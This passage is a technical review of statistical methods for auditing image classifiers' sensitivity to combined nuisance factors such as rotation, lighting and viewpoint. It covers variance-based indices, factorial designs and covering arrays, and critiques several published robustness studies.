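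The *sensobol* package also uses a dummy factor to compute a threshold for total indices. In the example with eight inputs, this threshold is above the third input's estimated total index of 0.035, so Puy and colleagues treat that input as indistinguishable from error. The threshold is too strict, because the bootstrap interval for that index, 0.030 to 0.039, excludes zero, and the exact index is 0.034. Since Jansen's formula would give the dummy a total index of zero, the threshold must come from a less precise formula.

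Neither check helps if the failure does not appear in the sample. Suppose a classifier fails only when four factors each take one specific level out of five equally likely ones, which happens at one setting in 625. 1,024 random rows of A have about a 19% chance of including no such setting. If the classifier is otherwise always right, the variance in A is then zero. The indices, which divide by that variance, are undefined, and resampling the rows gives zero variance again.

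### How the formulas compare

Most comparisons of estimators use a few test functions, so their results may not carry over to other models. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) instead compares eight formulas for the total index in thousands of simulations with randomly drawn conditions. The simulations varied the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000), the function, the distribution of the inputs and the sampling method.

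| Formula | Median correlation between estimated and true ranks |
|---|---|
| Jansen; Janon/Monod; Razavi and Gupta; Azzini and Rosati | About 0.9 |
| Homma and Saltelli; Saltelli; Glen and Isaacs | About 0.35 |
| Pseudo-Owen | About 0.2 |

The formulas in the lower two rows sometimes reversed the true order of the inputs. In many of these simulations, a large share of the estimates were below 0 or above 1. Jansen's formula ranked the inputs well (about 0.9) even with 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly with 40 to 60. For six factors, that would be 240 to 360 runs in total, far fewer than the 8,192 needed for fairly precise values.

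The task in this comparison may have been easier than an image audit. In the random functions, about 20% of the effects accounted for about 80% of the total, so the leading inputs stood out, and no interaction involved more than three inputs. Jansen's formula may also have had a slight advantage, because Puy and colleagues used it, with 2,048 rows, to compute the "true" indices, but the gap between 0.9 and 0.35 is too large for this to explain. The share of active interactions did not affect any formula's accuracy, which is reassuring for an auditor looking for interactions.

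The best formula for estimating a first-order index depends on the size of the index. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) recommends one formula for indices above 0.4 and another for those below 0.1, where the first does poorly.

An auditor who needs only first-order indices can avoid the swaps. One method sorts an ordinary random sample by the value of one factor, divides it into bins, and averages the variance of the score within the bins. Settings in the same bin have nearly the same value of that factor and differ in everything else, so this average estimates the variance that remains when the factor is fixed. The same N runs can be used for every factor. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) tests a related rank-based method on a function with six inputs. With 700 runs, its errors were much smaller than those of a swap design with the same number of runs, which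 had only 100 rows. These advantages do not extend to interactions. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* leaves out total indices because estimating them from unstructured samples takes far more runs.

### Elementary effects and radial designs

Morris's method of elementary effects is a cheaper way to look for interactions. The auditor picks a random factor setting *z*, changes each factor once by a step Δ, and records

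EE_i = [f(z with factor i moved by Δ) − f(z)] / Δ.

The auditor repeats this from *r* starting points and summarises each factor by μ*, the mean absolute value of its effects, and σ, the standard deviation of those effects. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), this takes r(k + 1) settings for k factors, which is 70 for six factors and ten starting points. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris's method.

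In the 2×2 example, rotation lowers accuracy by 6 points in normal light and by 32 in dim light. If the starting points cover both conditions equally, μ* is 19 and σ is 13. For the additive classifier, rotation always has an effect of 6 points, so σ is zero. For the classifier that decides by brightness alone, brightening raises correctness by 100 points on images of A and lowers it by 100 on images of B. The plain average effect is zero, but μ* and σ are both 100.

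*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes how to use the two numbers to sort factors into three groups: negligible, linear without interactions, and nonlinear or interacting. The method cannot separate nonlinear factors from interacting ones. A high σ for rotation may mean that rotation interacts with light, or only that the first 10 degrees of rotation do less harm than the next 10.

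A radial design returns to the same starting point before changing the next factor, so it is a baseline sweep with one step per factor, repeated from random baselines. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) finds that it also works better for elementary effects than the usual design, in which each step starts where the last one ended. The tables A and A_i already form a radial design, with each row of A as a starting point. From the same runs, Morris's method averages the absolute differences, while Jansen's formula for the total index averages their squares. An auditor can therefore begin with ten rows, look at the elementary effects, and add rows until the total indices are precise enough. Estimating the total indices does not involve running B, so it requires N(k + 1) settings, or 7,168 for six factors and N = 1,024.

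A small number of starting points can easily miss an interaction. For example, rotation and light might each have five equally likely levels, with accuracy falling only when both are at one particular bad level. Changing rotation to a new random level then affects accuracy only if light is at its bad level and rotation moves into or out of its bad level, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. With ten starting points, there is about a 52% chance that all ten elementary effects of rotation are zero.

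The ranking by μ* also lacks the guarantee that the total index provides. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that μ* ranks inputs much as the total index does, but that nobody had formally proved a link. For squared derivatives there is a proven link, because their average gives an upper bound on the total index. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* computes such bounds with 200 runs of its model of metals. This method can work for a logit but not for a decision, because a decision changes only in jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero at nearly every setting, however much the decision depends on the factor.

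### Polynomial surrogates

A surrogate is a simple function that approximates the classifier's score and takes almost no compute to run. The auditor tests the classifier at a sample of settings, fits the surrogate to the scores, and computes the surrogate's indices. In polynomial chaos, the method that Bahr and colleagues used for their weld classifier, the surrogate is a sum of orthogonal polynomials in the factors. Orthogonal means that the product of any two different polynomials has a mean of zero over the chosen distribution. The surrogate's variance is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms, and the auditor can compute the indices directly from the coefficients.

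The 2×2 example shows how. Let r be −1 for upright and +1 for rotated images, and d be −1 for normal and +1 for dim light. The accuracy is then exactly

84.5 − 9.5r − 8.5d − 6.5rd.

The squared coefficients 90.25, 72.25 and 42.25 are the variances of the two main effects and the interaction. A factor with more than two levels has several terms, such as a linear and a squared one, and the auditor adds their variances.

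Bahr and colleagues fitted a polynomial of total order up to four to 1,000 settings. With three factors, this polynomial has 35 coefficients. It would have 210 with six factors and 1,001 with ten, and the auditor needs more settings than coefficients. Log-odds suit this method because they can take any value, as a polynomial can.

The relative error of their fit was 0.057. The auditor should measure this error on settings left out of the fit, because the indices describe the surrogate and apply to the classifier only as far as the two agree. Azzini and colleagues recommend surrogates only when the output varies smoothly and there are not too many factors. A logit may vary smoothly, but correctness jumps between 0 and 1. Even for a logit, a low-order polynomial may smooth over a sharp drop in a small part of the range while the average error stays low.

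### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design uses very few settings by testing each factor at only two levels. Five such factors have 32 combinations, but a standard design uses only eight. The auditor lists all eight combinations of rotation, dimming and tilt, then sets the level of noise to the product of rotation and dimming, and the level of blur to the product of rotation and tilt. In the table below, "+" stands for rotated, dim, tilted, noisy or blurred. The last column shows the accuracy of the classifier from the 2×2 table, assuming that it does not respond to tilt, noise or blur.

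| Rotation | Dimming | Tilt | Noise | Blur | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | + | 96 |
| + | − | − | − | − | 90 |
| − | + | − | − | + | 92 |
| + | + | − | + | − | 60 |
| − | − | + | + | − | 96 |
| + | − | + | − | + | 90 |
| − | + | + | − | − | 92 |
| + | + | + | + | + | 60 |

Each main effect compares four settings with the other four, so every estimate uses all the runs. The estimate for rotation, −19 points, is correct. But the noisy images average 78% and the others 91%, so noise appears to lower accuracy by 13 points, although it has no effect on the classifier. The whole difference comes from the interaction between rotation and dimming, because its column is identical to the column for noise. Statisticians call two effects aliased if a design cannot separate them. Aliasing can also hide a real effect. If the auditor had reversed the signs in the noise column,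 the interaction would have made noise appear to raise accuracy by 13 points, which would have canceled out a real loss of the same size.

The resolution of a design measures how serious the aliasing is. If the factors are numbered 1 to 5 in the order of the table, then 4 = 12 and 5 = 13. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I. Multiplying both sides of each equation by its left-hand side therefore gives I = 124 and I = 135, and multiplying these two gives I = 2345. The products 124, 135 and 2345 are called words, and the resolution is the length of the shortest word, which is three. Multiplying the first two words by 1 gives 1 = 24 and 1 = 35, so the main effect of rotation, factor 1, is also aliased with the interactions 24 and 35.

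The table of designs in the handbook from NIST confirms this, listing five factors in eight runs as resolution III and in 16 runs as resolution V. NIST's *Tabulated Designs* gives the same values. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* builds the eight-run design from the same two products and lists no clear effects for it. The NIST handbook gives these numbers of runs:

| Resolution | Most serious aliasing | 5 factors | 6 factors | 10 factors |
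|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects with two-factor interactions | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| IV | Two-factor interactions with each other | – | 16 | 32 |
| V or higher | Two-factor interactions with larger interactions | 16 | 32 | 128 |

NIST recommends resolution III designs, and sometimes resolution IV, for picking out a few important main effects, assuming that interactions are small by comparison. An auditor who suspects a hidden shortcut cannot rely on that assumption and should choose resolution V or higher.

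Plackett–Burman designs, which can test up to 11 factors in 12 runs, also have resolution III but spread the aliasing out. Each two-factor interaction affects the estimates for every factor not involved in it. In the example, the false 13-point effect attributed to noise would become a false effect of about 4 points for each of nine factors, which an auditor might mistake for random error.

Two-level designs also miss failures in the middle of a range. Definitive screening designs add a middle level and, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, need as few as 2k + 1 runs for k factors, or 13 for six. But the low-order model fitted to a screening design's results has no term for a failure that occurs only when four factors are each at a particular level. Covering arrays, which include every combination of levels for small groups of factors,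 are better for finding such failures.

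## Experiments that vary several image factors together

Researchers have tested image models under combined changes for years, but few have measured the interactions. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) built 69 test sets of 500 small photographs each. Some sets had two kinds of noise, and others had noise and a rotation of up to 60 degrees. They applied each pair of changes in both orders, since rotating a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a rotated one. For each classifier they reported the mean accuracy over all the sets and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean). A large coefficient shows that accuracy depends on the conditions, but it combines the main effects of noise and rotation with their interaction. The accuracies on the individual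 sets would have been enough to separate these effects.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six changes, such as blur, inverted colours or a quarter turn. They then tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six changes. Accuracy on handwritten characters, objects and faces was close to its ceiling for single changes, far above chance for two, and rarely above chance for five or six. This decline doesn't establish an interaction, because accuracy would also fall with each extra change if the losses simply added up.

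*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) describes 22 test conditions for robots that learn from demonstrations. Sixteen change one of four factors, and the other six change several together. These six combinations are meant as stress tests, not as a full breakdown of the interactions. Three of them change only two factors, so the formula for a 2×2 table could be applied to them. The other three change all four, so an unexpectedly large drop in performance would not reveal which factors interact.

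### A planted shortcut that barely shows

The shape classifier described earlier had horizontal position as a planted shortcut and a gap in its training orientations. Sarkar audited it on a balanced set of 5,000 images from dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on black. The audit used a separate one-way analysis of variance for each factor, grouping the losses by that factor's level without accounting for the other factors.

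The resulting F-statistics are hard to compare, because they depend on the number of levels. For a factor with *m* levels, the share of the variance in loss that lies between levels is

(m − 1)F / [(m − 1)F + 5,000 − m].

This share is a rough estimate of the first-order index. If every level formed its own group, the figures are:

| Factor | Levels | F | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 26.5% |
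| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.1% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% |
| Scale | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% |

A factor with 32 levels and no effect would get about 0.6% by chance, so the planted shortcut hardly stands out. Its effects cancel out because a one-way analysis averages the loss over the shapes, just as overall accuracy averaged over the classes in the earlier example of a classifier that decides by brightness alone. Grouping the images by both position and shape would expose the shortcut, because the loss would be lower for shapes at their training positions and higher for shapes at other positions.

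The main effects in the table add up to about 37% of the variance. The five factors determine a dSprites image, so nearly all of the remaining 63% must come from interactions, which Sarkar did not measure. Sarkar acknowledges that a one-way analysis measures only marginal effects and that models with strong interactions may need a larger design.

Horizontal position was still statistically significant, because 5,000 images are enough to detect a small effect. Scale and vertical position were also significant, although Sarkar had planted no shortcut in either. Under Sarkar's rule, a nuisance factor with a significant F is a shortcut unless the model does much worse on levels that were rare or absent in training. All three factors would be shortcuts under that rule, but Sarkar labels only horizontal position as one.

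Sarkar also proposes a smaller design, calls it resolution IV, and says its eight runs give unconfounded main effects for five two-level factors. By standard design theory, eight runs allow resolution IV for no more than four factors. With five, the design has only resolution III, so the interactions that a hidden shortcut produces can distort the main effects. The mistake does not affect the reported F-statistics, because the audits used hundreds or thousands of images instead of eight.

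### Sensitivity to other factors after retraining

Based on the audit, Sarkar fine-tuned the network on 2,000 new images with more varied orientations and 500 new pairs that differed only in horizontal position, which raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Another version also penalised the network for representing the two images of a pair differently. The F-statistic for horizontal position then fell to 1.0, the value expected for a factor with no main effect, but accuracy reached only 75.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of images drawn from the full balanced collection, without using the audit, gave 82.4% or 85.1%, depending on the sampling method. The comparison favours those images because the test set came from the same collection, but the results are no evidence that the audit improved the choice of training data.

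In a second experiment, a network assigned each pixel of a computer-generated scene to one of four classes. The 500 training scenes varied only in object material, while five other factors stayed fixed. Sarkar audited the network on 400 balanced scenes, retrained it with the penalty using 100 new scenes and 200 matched pairs, and audited it again. The shares below use the same conversion as before, with 400 in place of 5,000.

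| Factor | F before | F after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | 31% | 5% |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | 5% | 33% |
| Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 | 3% | 1% |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4% | 1% |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | 1% | 40% |
| Object material | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 0% |

Sarkar calls the dependence on the background a shortcut, but background complexity was the same in every training scene, so it could not have predicted any label. A gap in the training data, like the one for orientation in the first experiment, better explains the high F-statistic.

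The rise in camera angle's F-statistic, from 2.2 to 134.5, is the main evidence for what Sarkar calls sensitivity transfer. Sarkar suggests that when the penalty stops the network from encoding one nuisance factor, it uses the freed capacity to encode others. This may be right, but an F-statistic is a ratio, so it can also rise because the rest of the variation has shrunk. Retraining raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect, so the shortfall shrank 26-fold. If the losses shrank by the same factor, their variance shrank by a factor of 26², or 676. Camera angle's share of that variance grew about 37-fold, so the variance it caused would still have fallen to about an eighteenth of its original value.

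Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after retraining would settle the matter, but Sarkar reports only the ratios. Sarkar also did not audit the network trained on the same data without the penalty, which reached an overlap of 0.9995, so the experiment does not establish that the penalty caused the change. In the first experiment, the F-statistic for scale rose from 5.8 to 26.3 after retraining, as scale's share of the variance rose from 0.6% to 2.6%.

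### Generators that change two things at once

All these audits assume that the software changes only the factor the auditor selects. Sarkar tested what happens when this assumption fails, using two generators of coloured shapes. In the faulty one, a "rough" style also made objects 30% larger, and a "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. The F-statistic rose for style and fell for size. Objects with the same nominal size appeared in several actual sizes, which increased the variation within each size level.

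Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect an entangled generator, meaning one that changes another factor along with the chosen one. But the evidence is a comparison between two generators, one of them known to be sound. An auditor with only the faulty generator would see an F-statistic of 7.1 for style, which could equally mean that the classifier responds to style itself. The F-statistic for shape also fell from 8.7 to 4.6, almost as large a change as the rise for style, although the fault did not involve shape. Measuring the objects in the generated images would check for entanglement more directly, without a classifier.

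### Interaction shares in two factory classifiers

The polynomial chaos study by Bahr and colleagues did estimate interactions, for the weld classifier and the BMW emblem classifier introduced earlier. For the emblems, they set up a camera, an adjustable lamp and an angle scale, and took photographs at 100 settings, compared with 1,000 settings for the edited weld image. The variance of the log-odds divides as follows:

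| Term | Weld classifier | Emblem classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.368 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | – |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 | 0.403 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 | – |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 | – |
| All three | 0.061 | – |

In the weld classifier, interactions account for 35% of the variance. Each factor's total index, the sum of all terms that include it, is 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. The interaction between brightness and rotation is 0.03, but Bahr and colleagues misread their own result and report 0.03 as the influence of each of these two factors.

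In the emblem classifier, the interaction is larger than either main effect. The estimate is less certain, because the fitted polynomial had a relative error of 0.23, four times the error for the welds, and Bahr and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the indices.

Some of this interaction is probably unavoidable, because the range of light included complete darkness. Rotation cannot matter in a black photograph, so if it matters in normal light, the two factors interact. An auditor could check how much of the 0.403 comes from very dark photographs by repeating the analysis with only light levels at which a person can still recognise the emblem.

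The choice of score can also contribute to the measured interaction. With more than two classes, the log-odds of one class is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. That logarithm is generally not additive in the image factors, even if every logit is. The shares therefore show that the factors' effects on the log-odds depend on one another, but not that each logit contains an interaction.

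### Interactions inside the network

Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, used a different kind of score, the activations of units throughout a network, including its final layer. They tested three older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, with two sets of simultaneous changes. The first set erased a rectangle, sharpened the image, shifted its pixels, removed its colour and blurred it. The second changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and also mirrored, rotated and locally blurred the image. They also treated the image's class and the order of the changes as factors.

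They calculated first-order indices, total indices and Shapley values for each unit. Shapley values divide the whole variance among the factors. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the explained variance when the factors are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If the factors are independent, this divides each interaction equally among the factors involved. In the 2×2 example with rotated and dim images, the interaction's share of 0.21 is split in half, which gives about 0.54 for rotation and 0.46 for brightness. Unlike the total indices, these values add up to 1.

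The order of the changes had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it affected the activations mainly through interactions. Its Shapley values were also low. One possible reason is that an interaction of eight factors counts in full towards each factor's total index, but only an eighth of it counts towards each factor's Shapley value. The sampling also differed. For the Shapley values, Kharyuk and colleagues left out some of the changes at random, and order matters less when there are fewer changes.

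Sensitivity inside the network did not always match the effect on accuracy. Changing the hue lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 69.7% to 55.3%, while mirroring the images lowered it only to 69.6%. Yet the Shapley values for mirroring showed clear spatial patterns.

The indices for the final layer also depended heavily on the method. For erasing in AlexNet, the five classes with the highest first-order indices included "screen", "television" and "monitor", all objects with a large plain rectangle, but none of the indices was above 0.06. The five classes with the highest Shapley values were entirely different, led by "rock python" at 0.58. To check the first list, Kharyuk and colleagues amplified the activations most sensitive to erasing and measured how much the network's top five predictions overlapped with the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap reached 0.137 in AlexNet but at most about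 0.005 in the other two networks.

These results measure interactions but mostly do not show which factors interact, because Kharyuk and colleagues published the indices for pairs of factors only with their code.

### Rendered scenes

Software that renders three-dimensional scenes can change the camera or the lighting without the side effects of editing a photograph. Many tests with such scenes still change only one factor at a time. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tests world models, which predict how a scene will develop, in this way.

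Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, used a game engine to vary viewpoint, material, background, light colour and fog around a shared baseline, with 160 images per setting. For the large vision model DINOv2-L, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst settings was 25.6 percentage points for viewpoint and 21.3 for material, but only 4.4 for light colour. ResNet-50, an older network, was more sensitive to light colour, with a gap of 11.3 points. Fog raised accuracy by 1.9 points for DINOv2-L and 0.6 for ResNet-50. Leinberger calls this effect statistically consistent, but it amounts to three more correct images out of 160 for DINOv2-L and one more for ResNet-50.

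Leinberger also rendered every object in nine colours of plastic from all five viewpoints. The interaction between colour and viewpoint could be measured from this full factorial design, but Leinberger reports only averages for each colour and each viewpoint. DINOv2-L scored 48.1% on objects with their original surfaces and about 31% on plastic ones, and Leinberger attributes the 17-point gap to the loss of texture. This gap appears to conflict with the results by viewpoint, where accuracy was about the same for original and plastic surfaces at each viewpoint.

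The 48.1% probably comes from the front view alone, since it equals 77 correct answers out of 160, while the figures for plastic average over all five viewpoints. DINOv2-L was right only about 17% of the time on views from above. In the first dataset, its accuracy on original surfaces averaged 32.6% over the five viewpoints, only about two points above the figure for plastic. Most of the apparent effect of texture is therefore probably due to viewpoint.

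*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a test of how vision models represent viewing direction. The test varies the light, the object colours and the floor, first separately and then together. A larger error in the combined test would not by itself show that these factors interact, because that test also varies the objects' shapes.

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *MAPS*, varying nine factors together: the distance, elevation, direction and roll of the camera, the power and two angles of the light, and the hue and saturation of the background. They collected 2,618 three-dimensional models of everyday objects and animals and tested 20 classifiers on 100 of the classes. They rendered each object at 5,000 settings chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides every factor's range into 5,000 equal slices and uses each slice once. The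 score was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.

They fitted a separate linear model of the margin for each pair of classifier and object, so opposite effects on different objects do not cancel in the fit. They also put the factors and the margin on a common scale, so the squared coefficient of a factor such as distance is roughly the share of the margin's variance that a straight line explains. This share cannot exceed the factor's first-order index.

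Distance had the largest average coefficient, and the margin shrank as the camera moved away. Distance and elevation were among the three most important factors for all 20 classifiers. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both classify about 69.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but they differed markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power.

The importance of distance, like that of any factor, depends on the range tested. The camera moved from 1 to 8 units away, so an object appeared roughly an eighth as wide at the farthest point as at the nearest. Galella and colleagues confirmed that at least one classifier could recognise every object under suitable conditions, although five objects, including a bullet train, required a closer camera than the audit allowed. This check rules out defective models of the objects, but a distant object may still be too small for a person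 to recognise.

A second fit added squared terms and products of two factors. It showed that the margin fell disproportionately at very low and very high camera angles, which a straight line cannot capture. The products measure interactions, but Galella and colleagues add up the coefficients for each factor, so their results do not identify the important pairs. The sums are also not shares of variance, and many terms in the fit were strongly correlated, which makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. With 5,000 scores for each object and classifier, the renders could support a second-order polynomial chaos model, which has only 55 coefficients for nine factors. If it fitted the margin well, this model would give the share of variance for each of the 36 pairs.

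## Testing combinations of factors for failures

Combination testing, a method from software engineering, aims to find the settings at which a classifier fails. An auditor cannot identify these settings from the variance shares of factor pairs alone. Instead, the auditor changes several factors at once, runs the test images at each chosen setting, and checks whether accuracy falls below the threshold.

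### Rare failures and variance shares

The flickering lamp was a severe but rare failure with a small total index. A rare failure can also leave all the nuisance factors together with a small total index. Suppose a classifier always gets the same 10% of images wrong, and gets every image wrong at 0.5% of the factor settings. The failure has a variance of 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005, while the ordinary errors have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The failure therefore adds about 5% as much variance as the ordinary errors, so the total index of all the nuisance factors together is about 0.05. No single factor can have a higher total index than that, so an auditor who ignores indices below 0.1 would drop every factor and miss the failure.

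The usual sample for estimating the indices uses only one image per setting, which makes this failure hard to see. About five of 1,024 random rows would have a bad setting, and their errors would look like the hundred or so ordinary errors. Running 200 images at a single bad setting would give 0% accuracy and make the failure obvious. Combination tests therefore use many images at each of a few settings.

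Reliability engineers instead divide the variance of the failure event itself. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) describes indices for a score that is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. For a classifier, the auditor could set this score to 1 at settings where accuracy falls below the threshold, so ordinary errors no longer add to the variance. But evaluating each setting then requires the whole test set, and the indices still do not identify the bad settings. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) computes such indices for failures of the Ishigami function, using 500,000 runs. The first-order indices are small and the three total indices are high and similar, so the inputs cause failures jointly. An engineer would still not know which values to avoid. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity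 with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that sensitivity methods not designed for rare events usually perform worse when failures are rare.

### Covering arrays

Testing every combination is rarely affordable, so software testers use covering arrays. A covering array of strength *t* is a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for every group of *t* factors. With *t* = 2, testers call the method pairwise testing. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

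| Test | Rotation | Light | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Normal | Sharp |
| 2 | Upright | Dim | Blurred |
| 3 | Rotated | Normal | Blurred |
| 4 | Rotated | Dim | Sharp |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. The classifier that fails on rotated, dim images would fail test 4, but one that fails only on images that are rotated, dim and blurred would pass all four tests.

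For the earlier sweep of rotation, brightness and tilt, with five levels each, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. The auditor numbers each factor's levels from 0 to 4, with 0 as the baseline, and tests all 25 combinations of rotation and brightness. For each combination, the auditor sets the tilt level to the remainder when the sum of the other two levels is divided by 5. Any two levels then determine the third, so each pair occurs exactly once. One test is the baseline, 12 change two factors and 12 change all three. None changes only one factor, so a failed test does not show whether one of the changes alone would have caused the failure. Adding the baseline sweep takes 12 more tests, for a total of 37 out of 125 possible combinations.

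The savings in tests increase with the number of factors. In the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) cover every three-way combination of ten two-level factors with 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. The number of tests is proportional to *v*^*t* log *n* for *n* factors with *v* levels each, where *t* is the strength, so adding factors requires few extra tests, but adding levels or raising the strength requires many. Six factors with ten levels each need at least 100 tests to cover all pairs and at least 1,000 to cover all triples. Random selection needs more tests for full coverage. For ten factors with four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues covered all triples with 151 tests, while random selection took more than 900.

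An array can also leave out impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage over valid combinations only. In its example, a rule about which software components work together excludes two of 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every valid pair in the other 34. An image auditor could use such a rule to exclude photographs that are too dark and blurred for a person to recognise.

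### What coverage guarantees

Suppose a failure occurs whenever *t* particular factors take particular levels, whatever the values of the others. An array of strength *t* that includes those levels must contain at least one test that fails. This guarantee does not cover failures that need more than *t* factors, or values between the tested levels. If dimming causes errors on rotated images only when the camera is level, the failure depends on three factors, and a pairwise array (*t* = 2) may miss it.

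The auditor must also know the correct answer for every test. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this can be the hardest part of testing software. In an image audit, the original label still applies as long as the changes leave the object recognisable.

A test of ten factors contains 45 pairs of values, so a failed test does not show which combination caused the failure. The auditor can rule out pairs that also occur in tests the classifier passed, then test each remaining pair with all the other factors at baseline.

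The case for small values of *t* comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a NASA database, 67% of failures needed only one parameter value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Across the systems studied, no failure needed more than six. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests and found that the share of value combinations each set covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it would find.

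These results may not carry over to classifiers. A fault in a program often appears only when a few variables meet a condition, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300". A classifier adds up evidence, so many small effects can combine to cause an error. If an image has a margin of 2.2 and each of eight changes lowers the margin by 0.3, the answer is still correct after seven changes but wrong after the eighth.

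In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) instead looked for combinations missing from the training data. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region in a two-dimensional map of image appearance. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of factor values all occurred among the upright digits, and 18% on images with at least one new pair. This gap does not prove that the missing pairs caused the errors, because the two groups may also contain different digits, some of which are harder to read when rotated.

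"Coverage" can also mean the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. DeepTest, an early tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), combined changes such as rotation, blur and fog to raise this share in networks that steer cars. It found thousands of errors, but activating more units doesn't guarantee that the tests cover combinations of factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other tools that build covering arrays from the objects shown together in an image or from regions of a network's internal representation. An auditor testing rotation and brightness needs an array built from those two factors.

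### Predicting combinations from smaller tests

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a tool, TestifAI, that tests every setting with at most two factors changed and predicts the results for the rest. With three factors at six levels each, including "no change", there are 216 settings. One changes nothing, 15 change one factor, 75 change two and 125 change all three. TestifAI runs the 91 settings in the first three groups and predicts the results for the other 125.

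The simplest prediction assumes that the factors act independently. If accuracy is 0.9 under one change, 0.8 under a second and 0.7 under a third, the prediction for all three is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

If accuracy is 1 without any change, adding the three losses instead gives a predicted accuracy of 0.4. Factors that are independent in this sense therefore interact when the auditor measures accuracy in percentage points.

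The product also counts ordinary errors more than once. One model that Arif and colleagues tested is right on 82.2% of unchanged images. If three changes had no effect on it, the rule would predict an accuracy of 0.822³, or 56%, for the combination. The auditor can correct this by dividing the accuracy under each change by the accuracy on unchanged images, multiplying the ratios together, and multiplying the result by the accuracy on unchanged images.

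To check for independence, Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test on the settings that change two factors. For each setting, with predicted accuracy *r*, observed accuracy *o* and N images, they compute

(o − r)² / [r(1 − r)/N]

and add up the results. Under independence, the sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are settings. The result depends heavily on N. If the prediction is 72% and the observed accuracy is 70%, a single setting contributes 2.0 with 1,000 images, which is unremarkable, and 19.8 with 10,000, which is overwhelming evidence against independence. The formula also treats the predictions as exact, although they come from measured accuracies, and the terms are not independent of one another if every setting uses the same images.

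Because factors often fail this test, TestifAI makes its predictions with a random forest, an average of many decision trees. The forest learns from the individual right and wrong answers in the one- and two-factor tests, and then estimates accuracy for settings that change three or four factors. Arif and colleagues tried it on five tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without changes | Factors |
|---|---|---|
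| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.7% | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in driving scenes | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | 97.6% | Darkening, codec error, blur, exposure |
| Pairs of questions with the same meaning | 91.2% | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

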